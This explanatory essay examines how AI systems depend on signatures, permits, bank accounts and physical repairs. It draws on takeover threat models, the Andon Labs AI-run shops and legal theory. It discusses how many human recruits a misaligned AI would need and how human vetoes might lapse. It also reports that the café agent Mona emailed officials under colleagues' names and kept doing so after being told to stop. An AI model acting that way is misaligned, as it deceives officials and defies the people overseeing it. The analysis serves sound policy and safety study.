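# Signatures, bank accounts and permits: how far AI systems depend on human institutions

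## What does it mean for an AI system to depend on human institutions?

AI systems run on chips in data centres, and people still do much of the physical work that keeps those data centres running. They mine the raw materials, build and repair the power stations, and replace failed parts. People also fill legal and administrative roles. They own the buildings, sign the electricity contracts and hold the bank accounts that pay for the power, after public officials have approved the plans. Good enough robots would remove the need for people to do the physical work, but people would still be needed in these legal and administrative roles.

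Residual dependence is whatever an AI system still needs from people after machines have taken over most of the work that sustains it. It consists of physical steps that no machine can yet do, such as difficult repairs, and institutional steps for which a law, a contract or an organisation's rule requires a human, such as signatures and permits. One job can involve both. Replacing a transformer at a substation, for example, takes a crew who know how to do it and authorisation from the utility.

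### Why killing everyone would doom the AI too

Residual dependence matters most to people who worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system needs people to keep it running, it cannot safely kill them. It also has reason to be careful about defying them, since they could stop work.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, made the argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the grid that powers data centres and make replacements for its broken parts. The graphics processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires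 one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, spread across the world with a few key firms at each stage. Engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads and pass it on by apprenticeship. An AI that killed all these people would probably lose its electricity, and later its chips.

AI Impacts accepts that a clever enough AI could perhaps work all this out for itself, but argues that it would have to practise before it could be sure, and that practice on that scale is hard to hide. People may struggle to tell whether an AI is deceiving them about its goals, but they would find it much easier to notice that it had started making semiconductors. Enslaving or persuading everyone with the relevant skills would also be hard, because there are so many of them in so many places. On AIs that do not care whether they survive, AI Impacts acknowledges that murder-suicide happens among humans,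 but argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize control.

The point about practice looks like the weakest of these. It assumes that an AI learning to make chips would arouse suspicion, but chip companies may well ask and pay for an AI to do this. A reader who commented under the essay objected more broadly that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses partial fixes. For example, if processors last five years or more, as the essay says, an AI that could keep the power on would have roughly that long to learn how to replace them. People would still have some time before an AI could do without them, but how much is an open question.

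Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, reached the same requirement when his team studied how an AI might kill every human through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that the AI would need to have that objective, control the key physical systems, win human help and stay hidden, and be able to keep operating without human support. AI Impacts holds that the AI needs this last ability to keep pursuing its goals afterwards, while Vermeer holds that it needs it just to finish killing everyone, because some people would survive the collapse of society. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, adds that moving the material for a machine civilisation across the globe takes a long time, however intelligent the planner.

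*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human involvement would help with almost no problem once a superintelligence exists. It cites chess, where a human partner now makes the computer play worse. The argument may well hold for an AI that already has better tools, but it leaves open how long the AI would need people while building those tools.

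### The last human step

An AI system can depend entirely on people even when they do only a small share of the work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates this with farming in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). Farmers who lost their tractors and other machinery would probably see yields fall by well over 90%, but yields would fall by 100% if the farmers were removed, because the machines would sit idle. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which the loss from removing humans first drops below 100%, because the machines can keep working by themselves, even if poorly. Before that point, a single indispensable human task is enough to keep the loss at 100%.

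An indispensable step differs from one that is merely slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, covers the slow kind. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 99%, even an infinite *s* gives a factor of only 100. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* makes this point about AI research: if AI gives little help with 1% of the workload, progress can go at most 100 times faster. An indispensable step can limit output more severely, because if the person who performs it refuses, output is zero, whatever the value of *s*. If the step is a required approval, the person who can refuse it has a veto.

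How much that power matters depends on how many people share it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls. Once it is down to thousands or hundreds, she said, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal in an attempted takeover. Needing ten million workers is a real obstacle for a misaligned AI, but it might be able to recruit enough people if it needed only three hundred.

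### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Cotra defined the term "self-sufficient AI" in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could survive without people. If every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

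The definition requires growth as well as survival. Staying switched on would take constant repair. Growth would take quartz mines, wafer plants, lithography machines and new power stations, and continued growth would take new science as the first sources of power and materials ran short. The machinery must also already be in place, so an AI that could run the power stations does not count if people still run them and the robots to replace those people do not exist. Cotra regards this last requirement as a strength of the definition, because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as AI can handle it.

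She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his case on how slowly machines spread through the physical world. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots face bigger problems because their hands can't match human touch, they break down too often, and they cost too much to repair. Even after a prototype has all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce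 100 million or a billion cheap, durable copies. He also worries about unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and that their brains are improving fast. She expects companies to train AI on chip workers' unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and thinks a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. She also takes seriously the possibility that AI could use tiny self-replicating machines, closer to biology, instead of humanoid robots.

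They disagree most sharply about how long AI systems will depend on people for the last few percent of the work. Lee expects a long dependence, with specialised machines taking over 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest. That remaining work would be scattered across the world, because a resource that comes from a mine in Chile requires somebody at that mine. Cotra expects the dependence to be short because general-purpose robots would take over the remaining tasks too, much as language models picked up coding and essay writing together.

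Lee and Cotra agree that an AI could hold power well before it was self-sufficient. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he doubts that anyone would tolerate it. Cotra's post allows that AI systems might take over and keep control while humans still did key physical tasks. Dependence therefore gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but it gives people much weaker protection against being ruled.

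Forecasts of AI ability have changed since Cotra's post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported in November that many people were revising their timelines, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. In the same month, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarised a conversation in which Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Neither milestone is self-sufficiency, and an AI could be superintelligent for some time before it had the mines and factories, but ten years no longer sounds like an aggressive guess.

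The exchange between Cotra and Lee is nearly all about physical steps. Lee mentions regulatory approval once, in passing, as one of the things that slow the spread of Waymo's driverless taxis. In a note to her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra doubts that regulation would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed, because the industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate. That describes AI research and chip design better than power stations or mines. Her argument is also about how soon companies would hand work to machines, but a company could automate every task on a site and still need a person to sign for the site. Her definition does not cover that need, because nobody would require a signature in a world without people.

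### Institutional steps

An AI system has no legal standing of its own. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an AI agent therefore cannot use ordinary financial services or enter binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor it, and even one that operates through a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. The paper proposes a blockchain-based alternative, so it may overstate how closed the existing system is to machines, but its basic description is a fair starting point.

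The agent lacks legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the fictional kind of legal personhood from the kind that humans have, which carries basic rights and which states recognise by granting a legal identity, for instance through birth registration. A company has the fictional kind, so it can own a data centre. The question is then which people the law requires a company to have.

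Two recent proposals would tie AI agents more closely to a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes linking every agent to an identified legal person, so that a counterparty's software can establish authority, capacity and liability at the moment the agent acts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require agents that take economically significant actions to present credentials from a registered entity, which investigators could trace to a human principal if necessary. It compares the duty to check those credentials to the identity checks that banks, hotels and notaries already perform. Either scheme would add institutional steps when physical ones may be disappearing.

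The human in an institutional step can provide an identity, a judgement or consent, or can simply be the person held liable. The usual arrangements are roughly as follows, though details vary by country.

| Step | Who demands a human | What the human supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a contract | The other party, with an eye to the courts | Consent, and someone to hold liable |
| Title (legally recognised ownership, as distinct from physical control) | Registries, and courts in a dispute | Identity, and someone to hold liable for the property |
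| Company | The company registry, which may ask for directors and for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company | Identity, a director's judgement, someone to hold liable |
| Bank account | The bank, which must verify its customers (the identity check, or "know your customer") | Identity |
| Permit | The public authority that issues it | A responsible applicant, and an official's judgement |
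| Grid connection | The grid operator, which must give interconnection approval before a power plant or large user can connect | A customer bound to pay, and an engineer's judgement |
| Procurement | The buyer's finance department and the seller's compliance staff | Consent to spend, and a buyer's identity |

In several rows, the rule may require only a legal person, which can be a company, in which case the human is one or more layers removed from the requirement. The rows also differ in how much thought the human has to give. An official reviewing a permit application has to understand something about the project, while a customer proving her identity to a bank only has to be who she says she is.

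Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AI replaces human labour, it can weaken people's influence over economies and states, including their influence through voting and consumer choice. If they are right, institutional steps such as signatures and permits could make up more of what people still control, just as people lose the political power to defend those steps.

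It remains to be settled whether signatures, permits and the other institutional steps could outlast the physical steps and become the last thing an AI system needs from people, and how the need for them would end. Robots replace workers site by site, and an observer can count the workers who are left, but a legal requirement for a human can lapse on the date a new statute takes effect. In practice it can lapse sooner, if the people in charge delegate the decision to software, or if a proxy (a person who performs the required act on behalf of someone or something else) signs whatever the software produces.

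## Where have AI-run businesses still needed people?

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened a boutique in San Francisco called Andon Market and a coffee shop in Stockholm called Andon Café, and put an AI agent in charge of each. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, a web browser and a payment card, so it can do things like place orders. Neither shop was making a profit by the autumn, but they give unusually concrete evidence of which jobs an AI could do alone and which ones people had to do.

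Andon Labs had started with vending machines. In a trial with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an agent called Claudius sold snacks to Anthropic employees, who talked it into handing out discount codes. It also gave away a tungsten cube. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters bankrupted another machine by manipulating it into giving away its whole stock. Those trials mostly tested the agent's judgement, whereas running a shop also requires a lease, staff and permits.

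### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district and gave the agent, Luna, its corporate credit card. SFist (2026) reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect it to make much money.

PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which draws on the company's own launch post, reports that Luna, the AI running the store, chose the concept, set the prices, found the stock, hired the staff and commissioned a muralist to paint the logo. Luna then did not schedule anyone to work on opening day. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that one employee said her phone interview went smoothly, but she found it jarring that Luna told her it was an AI only near the end.

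Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's two full-time hires. The company explained that, "for now", "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026). Luna told Sherwood News (2026) that it uses Stripe and Square for payments and Gusto for staff administration, while Andon Labs manages the computers it runs on. Andon Labs is presumably also the customer of record for all three services.

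*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice about two weeks after the shop opened, says most decisions happen without human input. When Luna runs into a constraint, it asks "the Board". The shop's website calls Andon Market "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner, but this is branding, since Luna cannot legally own anything.

People also had the final say in an August dismissal that headlines described as the first time an AI had fired a human. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it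 out. Andon Labs could have refused to act on the recommendation.

The shop later had no customers and was losing money fast, according to a September Slashdot item that cites a reporter's visit. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports losses, but says the employees were satisfied.

### Andon Café

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Andon Labs again signed the lease, and it gave the agent, Mona, a budget of about $21,000. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini, reportedly version 3.1 Pro. Andon Labs had switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 by the time a reporter visited in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

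Mona first read the lease and turned it into a list of tasks. The urgent ones were registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Within days it had advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed and was rejecting applicants. It hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* takes this account from Andon Labs' post of 4 May. Mona also set up internet service and opened accounts with wholesalers. It signed a three-year electricity contract, according to *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* on the coffee trade site Qahwa World.

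If that last report is right, the electricity supplier apparently accepted a contract signed by software, and a data centre needs a contract for its power too. Mona could sign because it was acting for a company that could pay. Whether such a signature is legally valid is a separate question, but the supplier evidently had no practical reason to ask for a human.

Mona was much worse at buying supplies. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until staff explained they would probably explode. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place emergency grocery orders, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. She told the Associated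 Press that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of that window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. By mid-May less than $5,000 of the budget was left, though much of the spending had gone on one-time setup costs, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). By November sales had fallen to fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). On many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's takings, before any wages or rent, and Andon Labs' money was keeping the business open.

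### BankID and the permits

BankID is an electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals, who use it to log in to public services and sign documents. An AI agent cannot get a BankID because the bank has to tie it to a person with a Swedish identity number. Some reports on the café say BankID blocked part of Mona's paperwork, while others credit Mona with getting the permits.

Those accounts mostly concern different permits. Landymore writes that Mona "secured" permits for outdoor seating. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop* (2026) reports that Mona requested permits, and Business Today reports that it applied for food permits, which is not the same as receiving them. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Andon Labs' own post about the outdoor seating permit. Mona applied through a police website that did not require BankID. It enclosed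 a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit.

Mona did secure the outdoor seating permit, and it could file that application itself because the website didn't ask for a BankID. Andon Labs' remark implies that BankID was an obstacle elsewhere, but it doesn't identify a filing that failed or a person who logged in instead. The food registration may have been one such filing, and an Andon Labs employee with a BankID probably helped, but neither is confirmed. PYMNTS reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office under a colleague's name because it reasoned that officials would respond better to a human, and that after being told to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name.

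Somebody at the police reviewed Mona's sketch and rejected it, but this did not keep the AI out, because Mona could submit a better one. A BankID login would have kept Mona out however good its sketch was, though an employee could have got past it in perhaps a minute. Whether an office has such a login may depend on how it built its website, so this barrier could appear or disappear without any change in permit law.

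### Sorting the human interventions

The table sorts what people did at the two shops. "Judgement" covers cases where a person corrected, reviewed or replaced a decision that the agent could have made itself.

| What people did | Where | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the lease | Both | Institutional |
| Supplied the starting money and the means to spend it | Both | Institutional |
| Acted as legal employer | Both | Institutional |
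| Logged in wherever a filing required BankID (implied, not documented) | Stockholm | Institutional |
| Reviewed the outdoor-seating application (the police) | Stockholm | Institutional, with real judgement |
| Carried out the dismissal | San Francisco | Institutional |
| Served customers and handled goods | Both | Physical |
| Painted the mural | San Francisco | Physical |
| Came in for the 5 a.m. delivery | Stockholm | Physical |
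| Warned that the eggs would explode | Stockholm | Judgement |
| Told Mona to stop using colleagues' names | Stockholm | Judgement |
| Reminded Luna of its policy and reviewed the dismissal | San Francisco | Judgement |
| Maintained the software | Both | Judgement, loosely |
| Changed the model | Stockholm | Judgement |

Software maintenance fits these kinds badly, because it is skilled technical work that a capable agent might do for itself. Another case belongs to two kinds. Andon Labs itself reports that Mona asked the baristas to pick up supplies on their way to work and pay with their personal credit cards. Carrying the supplies is physical work, but paying for them means lending the business a person's bank account.

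Most of the institutional steps came at the start. Once Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease and handed over a card, Luna could trade for months without another signature, whereas the baristas had to turn up every day. After the shops opened, Andon Labs could still cancel the card or switch off the agent, but it had to act to stop something, while before signing the lease it could have stopped the whole project by doing nothing.

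The institutional work also took very few people. Andon Labs was tenant, funder and employer in both cities, and *Andon Labs*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator, lists a team of ten. Cotra worried about an AI that needed only a few hundred recruits, but one willing company was already enough to handle the formal side of running a shop. Public officials and landlords still had to approve things, but they were dealing with an ordinary company and had little reason to refuse.

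The experiments cannot show how many of these steps the law required. The staff's employer had to have legal personality, but Andon Labs presents the arrangement as a protection for the staff. Its review of the dismissal may have been a legal precaution or a courtesy. A less careful owner might have told Luna to send the letter itself, which would have removed one human step.

### How much two small shops can show

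Andon Labs has a stake in how these stories come out. Its Y Combinator profile advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Petersson says the shops have zero human "decision-makers", though that is hard to reconcile with staff having reviewed the dismissal. He told Sources that he wanted a real-world example to show that AI is "way more than a chatbot". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco store beyond marketing the startup.

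Andon Labs publishes its agents' failures, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives exposing safety problems as the reason for building such businesses. That makes the stories about eggs and napkins fairly believable. But routine help, such as an employee logging in to a government website and filing a form, is the sort of intervention most likely to go unreported, because it makes a dull anecdote and undermines the claim of autonomy. Much of the press coverage relies on Andon Labs' posts and staff, so several articles repeating a claim are not several independent checks of it.

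Some of the human work also fell on people outside the company, and a count of Andon Labs' own interventions does not include it. Willison objects that experiments like this waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, such as the police officer who got the sketch. Suppliers had to deal with Mona's mistaken orders and its emails marked "EMERGENCY".

The sales figures are weak evidence of business skill, because the AI was itself an attraction. One customer paid Mona 9,000 kronor for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid 3,000 to have a pastry named after it. New cafés often lose money, and Andon Labs did not run a matching shop with a human manager, so nobody can say how much of the loss was the agent's fault. The ordering mistakes were made with the models and memory systems of spring 2026, and newer models may well make fewer. The café's switch to GPT 5.5 does not settle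 this, since the café would still need customers even if the new model ordered supplies better.

Mona obtained a permit from a public authority, and both agents hired people who then worked under their direction. Even a small sample is enough to show that an AI can do these things with a company's backing. The shops do not show what would happen without that company, because it was involved throughout. They also did not involve the permits and grid connections that a power station or a data centre needs, where officials have more reason to look closely at who is applying.

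Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening up its platform, which could let outsiders run similar businesses. The outsiders' results would be more useful if they recorded every time a person stepped in and whether a rule had required it.

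## How does a required signature differ from a required repair?

A data centre may have no power because its transformer has burnt out or because nobody has signed its supply contract. The supplier could solve the second problem within hours by waiving the signature, but the transformer must be repaired or replaced whatever anyone decides.

### Facts that exist because people accept them

The philosopher John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, sorts facts by whether they could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The gravitational pull between the earth and the moon could have, but a twenty-dollar bill could not, because paper and ink are money only while people treat them as money. Someone who thinks a genuine bill is worthless is still mistaken, but the fact he is mistaken about depends on what other people accept.

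Searle illustrates this with a community that builds a wall around its homes. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to get over. Over time it decays into a line of stones, which keeps people out only because everyone still accepts it as a boundary. Searle's general formula is "X counts as Y in context C". The stones count as a boundary in that community, much as a signed page counts as a contract and an official's stamp counts as permission to build.

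A transformer, like the wall while it stood, works because of its physical structure. If its windings melt, a parliament cannot restore power to the data centre by declaring that the transformer works.

In later work, Searle argues that declarations both create institutions and keep them in existence. If so, a further declaration can end an institutional step, as when a parliament repeals a rule. *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World* accepts that institutions depend on collective acceptance but argues that Searle overestimates the role of language. This disagreement affects how we understand the end of a requirement in practice. A repeal takes effect on a fixed date, but banks and landlords may keep asking for a human signature out of caution. A requirement can also fade without a repeal, because everyone has stopped asking for the signature. Neither a repeal nor a change in practice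 requires anyone to build a machine.

Searle also distinguishes a licence from money. A driving licence allows someone to do what she could physically do without it, whereas money buys nothing if nobody accepts it. Permits are like the licence, because a gas generator runs just as well without one, while bank balances and contracts are like money. An AI system that wanted to get something from people would therefore lose more from lacking a bank account than from lacking a permit, at least until an official noticed that the permit was missing.

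### What happens when the signature is missing

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related distinction between kinds of law in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. Criminal laws impose duties on people whatever they want, and usually attach a punishment. Other laws give people powers. English law, for instance, lets people leave their property by will if they sign the document in front of two witnesses. Someone who forgets the witnesses has committed no offence, but the will has no legal effect. Where a promise lacks the form that contract law requires, Hart writes, the rules "merely withhold legal recognition". He compares this to a footballer who misses the goal without breaking any rule.

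Signatures on contracts mostly work this way, as do the formalities for setting up a company or transferring title. If software signs where the law requires a human signature, there is probably no binding contract. That may make no visible difference for a long time. The electricity supplier in Stockholm apparently accepted a contract signed by Andon Café's AI manager, and a supplier can keep delivering power under a defective contract for years if neither side goes to court.

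Permits also usually impose a duty, so building without one can bring a fine or an order to stop. In Georgia, a company started installing off-grid generators for a data centre before it had state permits (Kann, 2026, *Georgia agency orders data center’s ‘pop-up’ power plant to halt construction*). The state's Environmental Protection Division ordered an immediate halt and asked for an explanation (WSB-TV, 2026, *Metro Atlanta data center didn’t have permits to start construction*). New Jersey fined a data centre in Vineland $1.1 million after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*). In both states, the missing permits didn't prevent installation and mattered only once somebody found out, whereas a missing fuel pump would stop a generator even if nobody knew about it.

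Hart probably drew his line too sharply. Kramer (2023), in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, points out that nullity sometimes works like a punishment. The law refuses to enforce contracts with children or with people of unsound mind partly to deter others from exploiting them. A legislature could deter automation in the same way, by refusing to enforce any contract that no human had approved. Companies would then have a reason to keep a person involved, even though it would not be a crime to leave people out.

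### Control without ownership

Ownership and control are separable in a similar way. The economist Yoram Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, distinguishes legal rights, which the state assigns, from what he calls economic rights, a person's ability, in expected terms, to use a thing or trade it for something else. Barzel regards economic rights as what people ultimately want and legal rights as a means of getting them. *Economic Property Rights*, a chapter he later wrote with Douglas Allen, describes legal rights as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for economic ones. A thief can use goods he doesn't legally own, and someone with every legal right to walk through Central Park at 11 p.m. may be robbed on the way. Squatters have a weaker hold on their land than legal owners do, which the chapter attributes to the weaker protection they can expect from police and courts rather than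 to the missing deed itself.

The phrase "in expected terms" makes an economic right a matter of degree. An AI that ran a data centre without legal title to it would have a strong economic right if it was very likely to keep control, and a weak one if the owner could easily switch it off. Luna had a weak economic right over Andon Market's budget because Andon Labs could cancel the card.

Geoffrey Hodgson, another economist, objects that Barzel's economic rights are only possession, and that property requires legally sanctioned rights. Barzel replies in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?* (2015) that both of his terms are meant to describe behaviour and carry no moral judgement. Hodgson seems right about the word, but Barzel's distinction is useful whatever its two halves are called, because a transformer works equally well for an owner and a thief.

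Legal title still lets an owner do things that control alone does not. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto's finding that many people in countries such as Egypt have no deed to land that those around them recognise as theirs. They can live there, but they can't use the land as security for a bank loan. An AI that controlled servers without title could keep running them, but would have the same trouble borrowing against them or selling them to a buyer who wanted proof of ownership.

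### If every human vanished

Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI gives a simple test for telling a required signature from a required repair. If a plague killed all humans, as she imagines in the Cotra and Lee debate, transformers would still fail and need replacing. The electricity contract would no longer matter, because the supplier, the courts and anyone else who might have asked for a signature would be gone.

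An AI system that already had the robots, mines and power stations to survive without people, and lacked only a signed permit, would therefore count as self-sufficient under Cotra's definition.

In her later Planned Obsolescence post, on milestones in automation, people stop working but are still alive, and their laws presumably still apply. If people were also unable to sign anything, a required signature could hold up the AI systems' work just as a required repair could.

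| | Every human dies | Humans are alive but neither work nor sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repair that no robot can do | The AI system still needs it | The AI system still needs it |
| Signature that the law requires | Nobody is left to require it | The project cannot lawfully go ahead |

A legally required signature can be the last thing an AI system needs from people, even after human labour has stopped being useful. Cotra uses "parity" for the point at which removing the AIs from a sector would slow it more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" for the point at which removing the humans would raise output. Chess has reached supremacy, and she calls the human member of a human-computer team "pure deadweight". A person whose approval the law requires could be deadweight in that sense and still be able to stop a power station by withholding approval.

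In a note to her earlier Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra says she expects an ambiguous period when people still do tasks here and there and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. A count of those people should exclude the ones who only sign things if it is meant to show whether the AIs could survive alone, but include them if it is meant to show who could stop the AIs now.

Some steps must be split into parts before the test will work on them. Before a grid operator connects a large data centre, its engineers calculate whether the lines can carry the load. If everyone vanished, the approval would lapse, but the lines would still have a limit, so an AI would have to do the calculation itself or risk burning them out. Searle makes a similar division for driving licences, where an examiner first finds out whether the applicant can drive and then grants the status of licensed driver.

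Rules built into machines are also hard to classify. A Swedish government website that requires a BankID login would still require it after all Swedes had died, as long as its server had power. This is the reverse of Searle's wall, because a social rule has become a physical barrier. An AI that needed something behind the login would have to break in or build a replacement, which is an engineering problem that doesn't require a human signature.

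A population of AIs might also maintain its own rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed how communities sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring and punishment. It suggests that populations of AI agents could use similar arrangements, but cautions that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas people can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. If such arrangements worked, AIs might well require approvals from one another, with no role for human approvals.

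### Labour and veto

An approval can take very little work, so the amount of human labour in a project is a poor guide to how much control people have over it. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a new power station for a data centre needs 200 human approvals, each taking 30 minutes, for a total of 100 hours of work. Software then starts preparing the files so thoroughly that each person spends only 5 seconds before approving, and the total falls to about 17 minutes. Any of the approvers can still stop the project by refusing. If the legislature then abolishes the requirement, it saves about 17 minutes of work and removes every approver's power to stop the project.

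| Stage | Human labour | Effect of one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes per approval | 100 hours | The project stops |
| 5 seconds per approval | About 17 minutes | The project stops |
| No approval required | None | None, since nobody has anything to refuse |

A researcher who tracked only the hours would see 99.7% of the change between the first two stages and might think the repeal was minor.

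The chance of a refusal shows the same thing. If each approver independently refuses with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* approvers refuses is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 1% and *n* at 200, this comes to about 87%. The formula does not include the time spent on each approval, but that time could still affect *q*, since someone who looks at a file for five seconds will probably find fewer reasons to refuse. A refusal also matters less if the developer can ask another signer.

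Suppose instead that a power station needs 200 repairs, each taking a worker 30 minutes, and robots learn to do 150 of them, then 190, then all 200. Human labour falls from 100 hours to 25, then to 5, then to zero. The number of repairs that workers could withhold falls from 200 to 50, then to 10, then to zero. Withholding the last few repairs may still stop the power station, so workers' power does not shrink in proportion to their hours. But to replace workers on each remaining repair, somebody has to develop a machine that can do it and deliver that machine to the site, which takes time and is fairly easy to see.

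The work of giving approvals can shrink over many years while people keep the power to refuse. A change in the law can then end that power in a single day. The legislature can also add new approval requirements as easily as it dropped the old ones, but it has no comparable way of removing a robot's ability to do a repair.

### When a missing contract cuts off the power

The main complication is that physical steps often depend on institutional ones. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Procedures for a Premise with No Service Agreement* allows an electricity retailer to sign up an occupant who has no valid agreement. If the retailer has the authority to disconnect, it may instead give the occupant at least ten days' notice that the power will go off. Another provision of the *Texas Administrative Code* lets the company that runs the wires disconnect a building that has no retailer on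 record, also after at least ten days' notice. These are ordinary retail rules, and a large data centre may well have negotiated its own terms. But under such rules, a missing contract can lead to a loss of electricity.

A required signature can therefore have considerable physical force behind it, but only while someone else controls a power supply that the data centre needs. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data centre in West Texas with no grid connection. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another off-grid site of about 2 gigawatts some 30 miles away. Pomerantz opposes such projects partly because of their pollution, but they also matter for control, because a utility cannot disconnect a site that was never connected to its grid.

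Off-grid sites still need fuel, spare parts and people to install those parts. A gas supplier, for example, could presumably cut off the gas over an unpaid bill. As an operator provides more of these itself, outsiders have fewer ways to cut it off when a contract or permit is missing, even if the law still requires the same signatures.

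## Can an AI sign a contract or own property?

In much of the world, an AI system can already make a contract that no human has read. The contract binds the person or company using the system, because the law treats the software as a tool. Property is harder for an AI to get, because an owner has to be a legal person and a transfer of land usually needs one human to sign in front of another.

### Contracts that nobody has read

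American law addressed contracts made by software about 25 years ago, with online shops and automatic ordering systems in mind. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action, or respond to electronic messages, without anyone reviewing it. Two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or saw the terms. The official comments describe a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and processes the shipment. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's briefing *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

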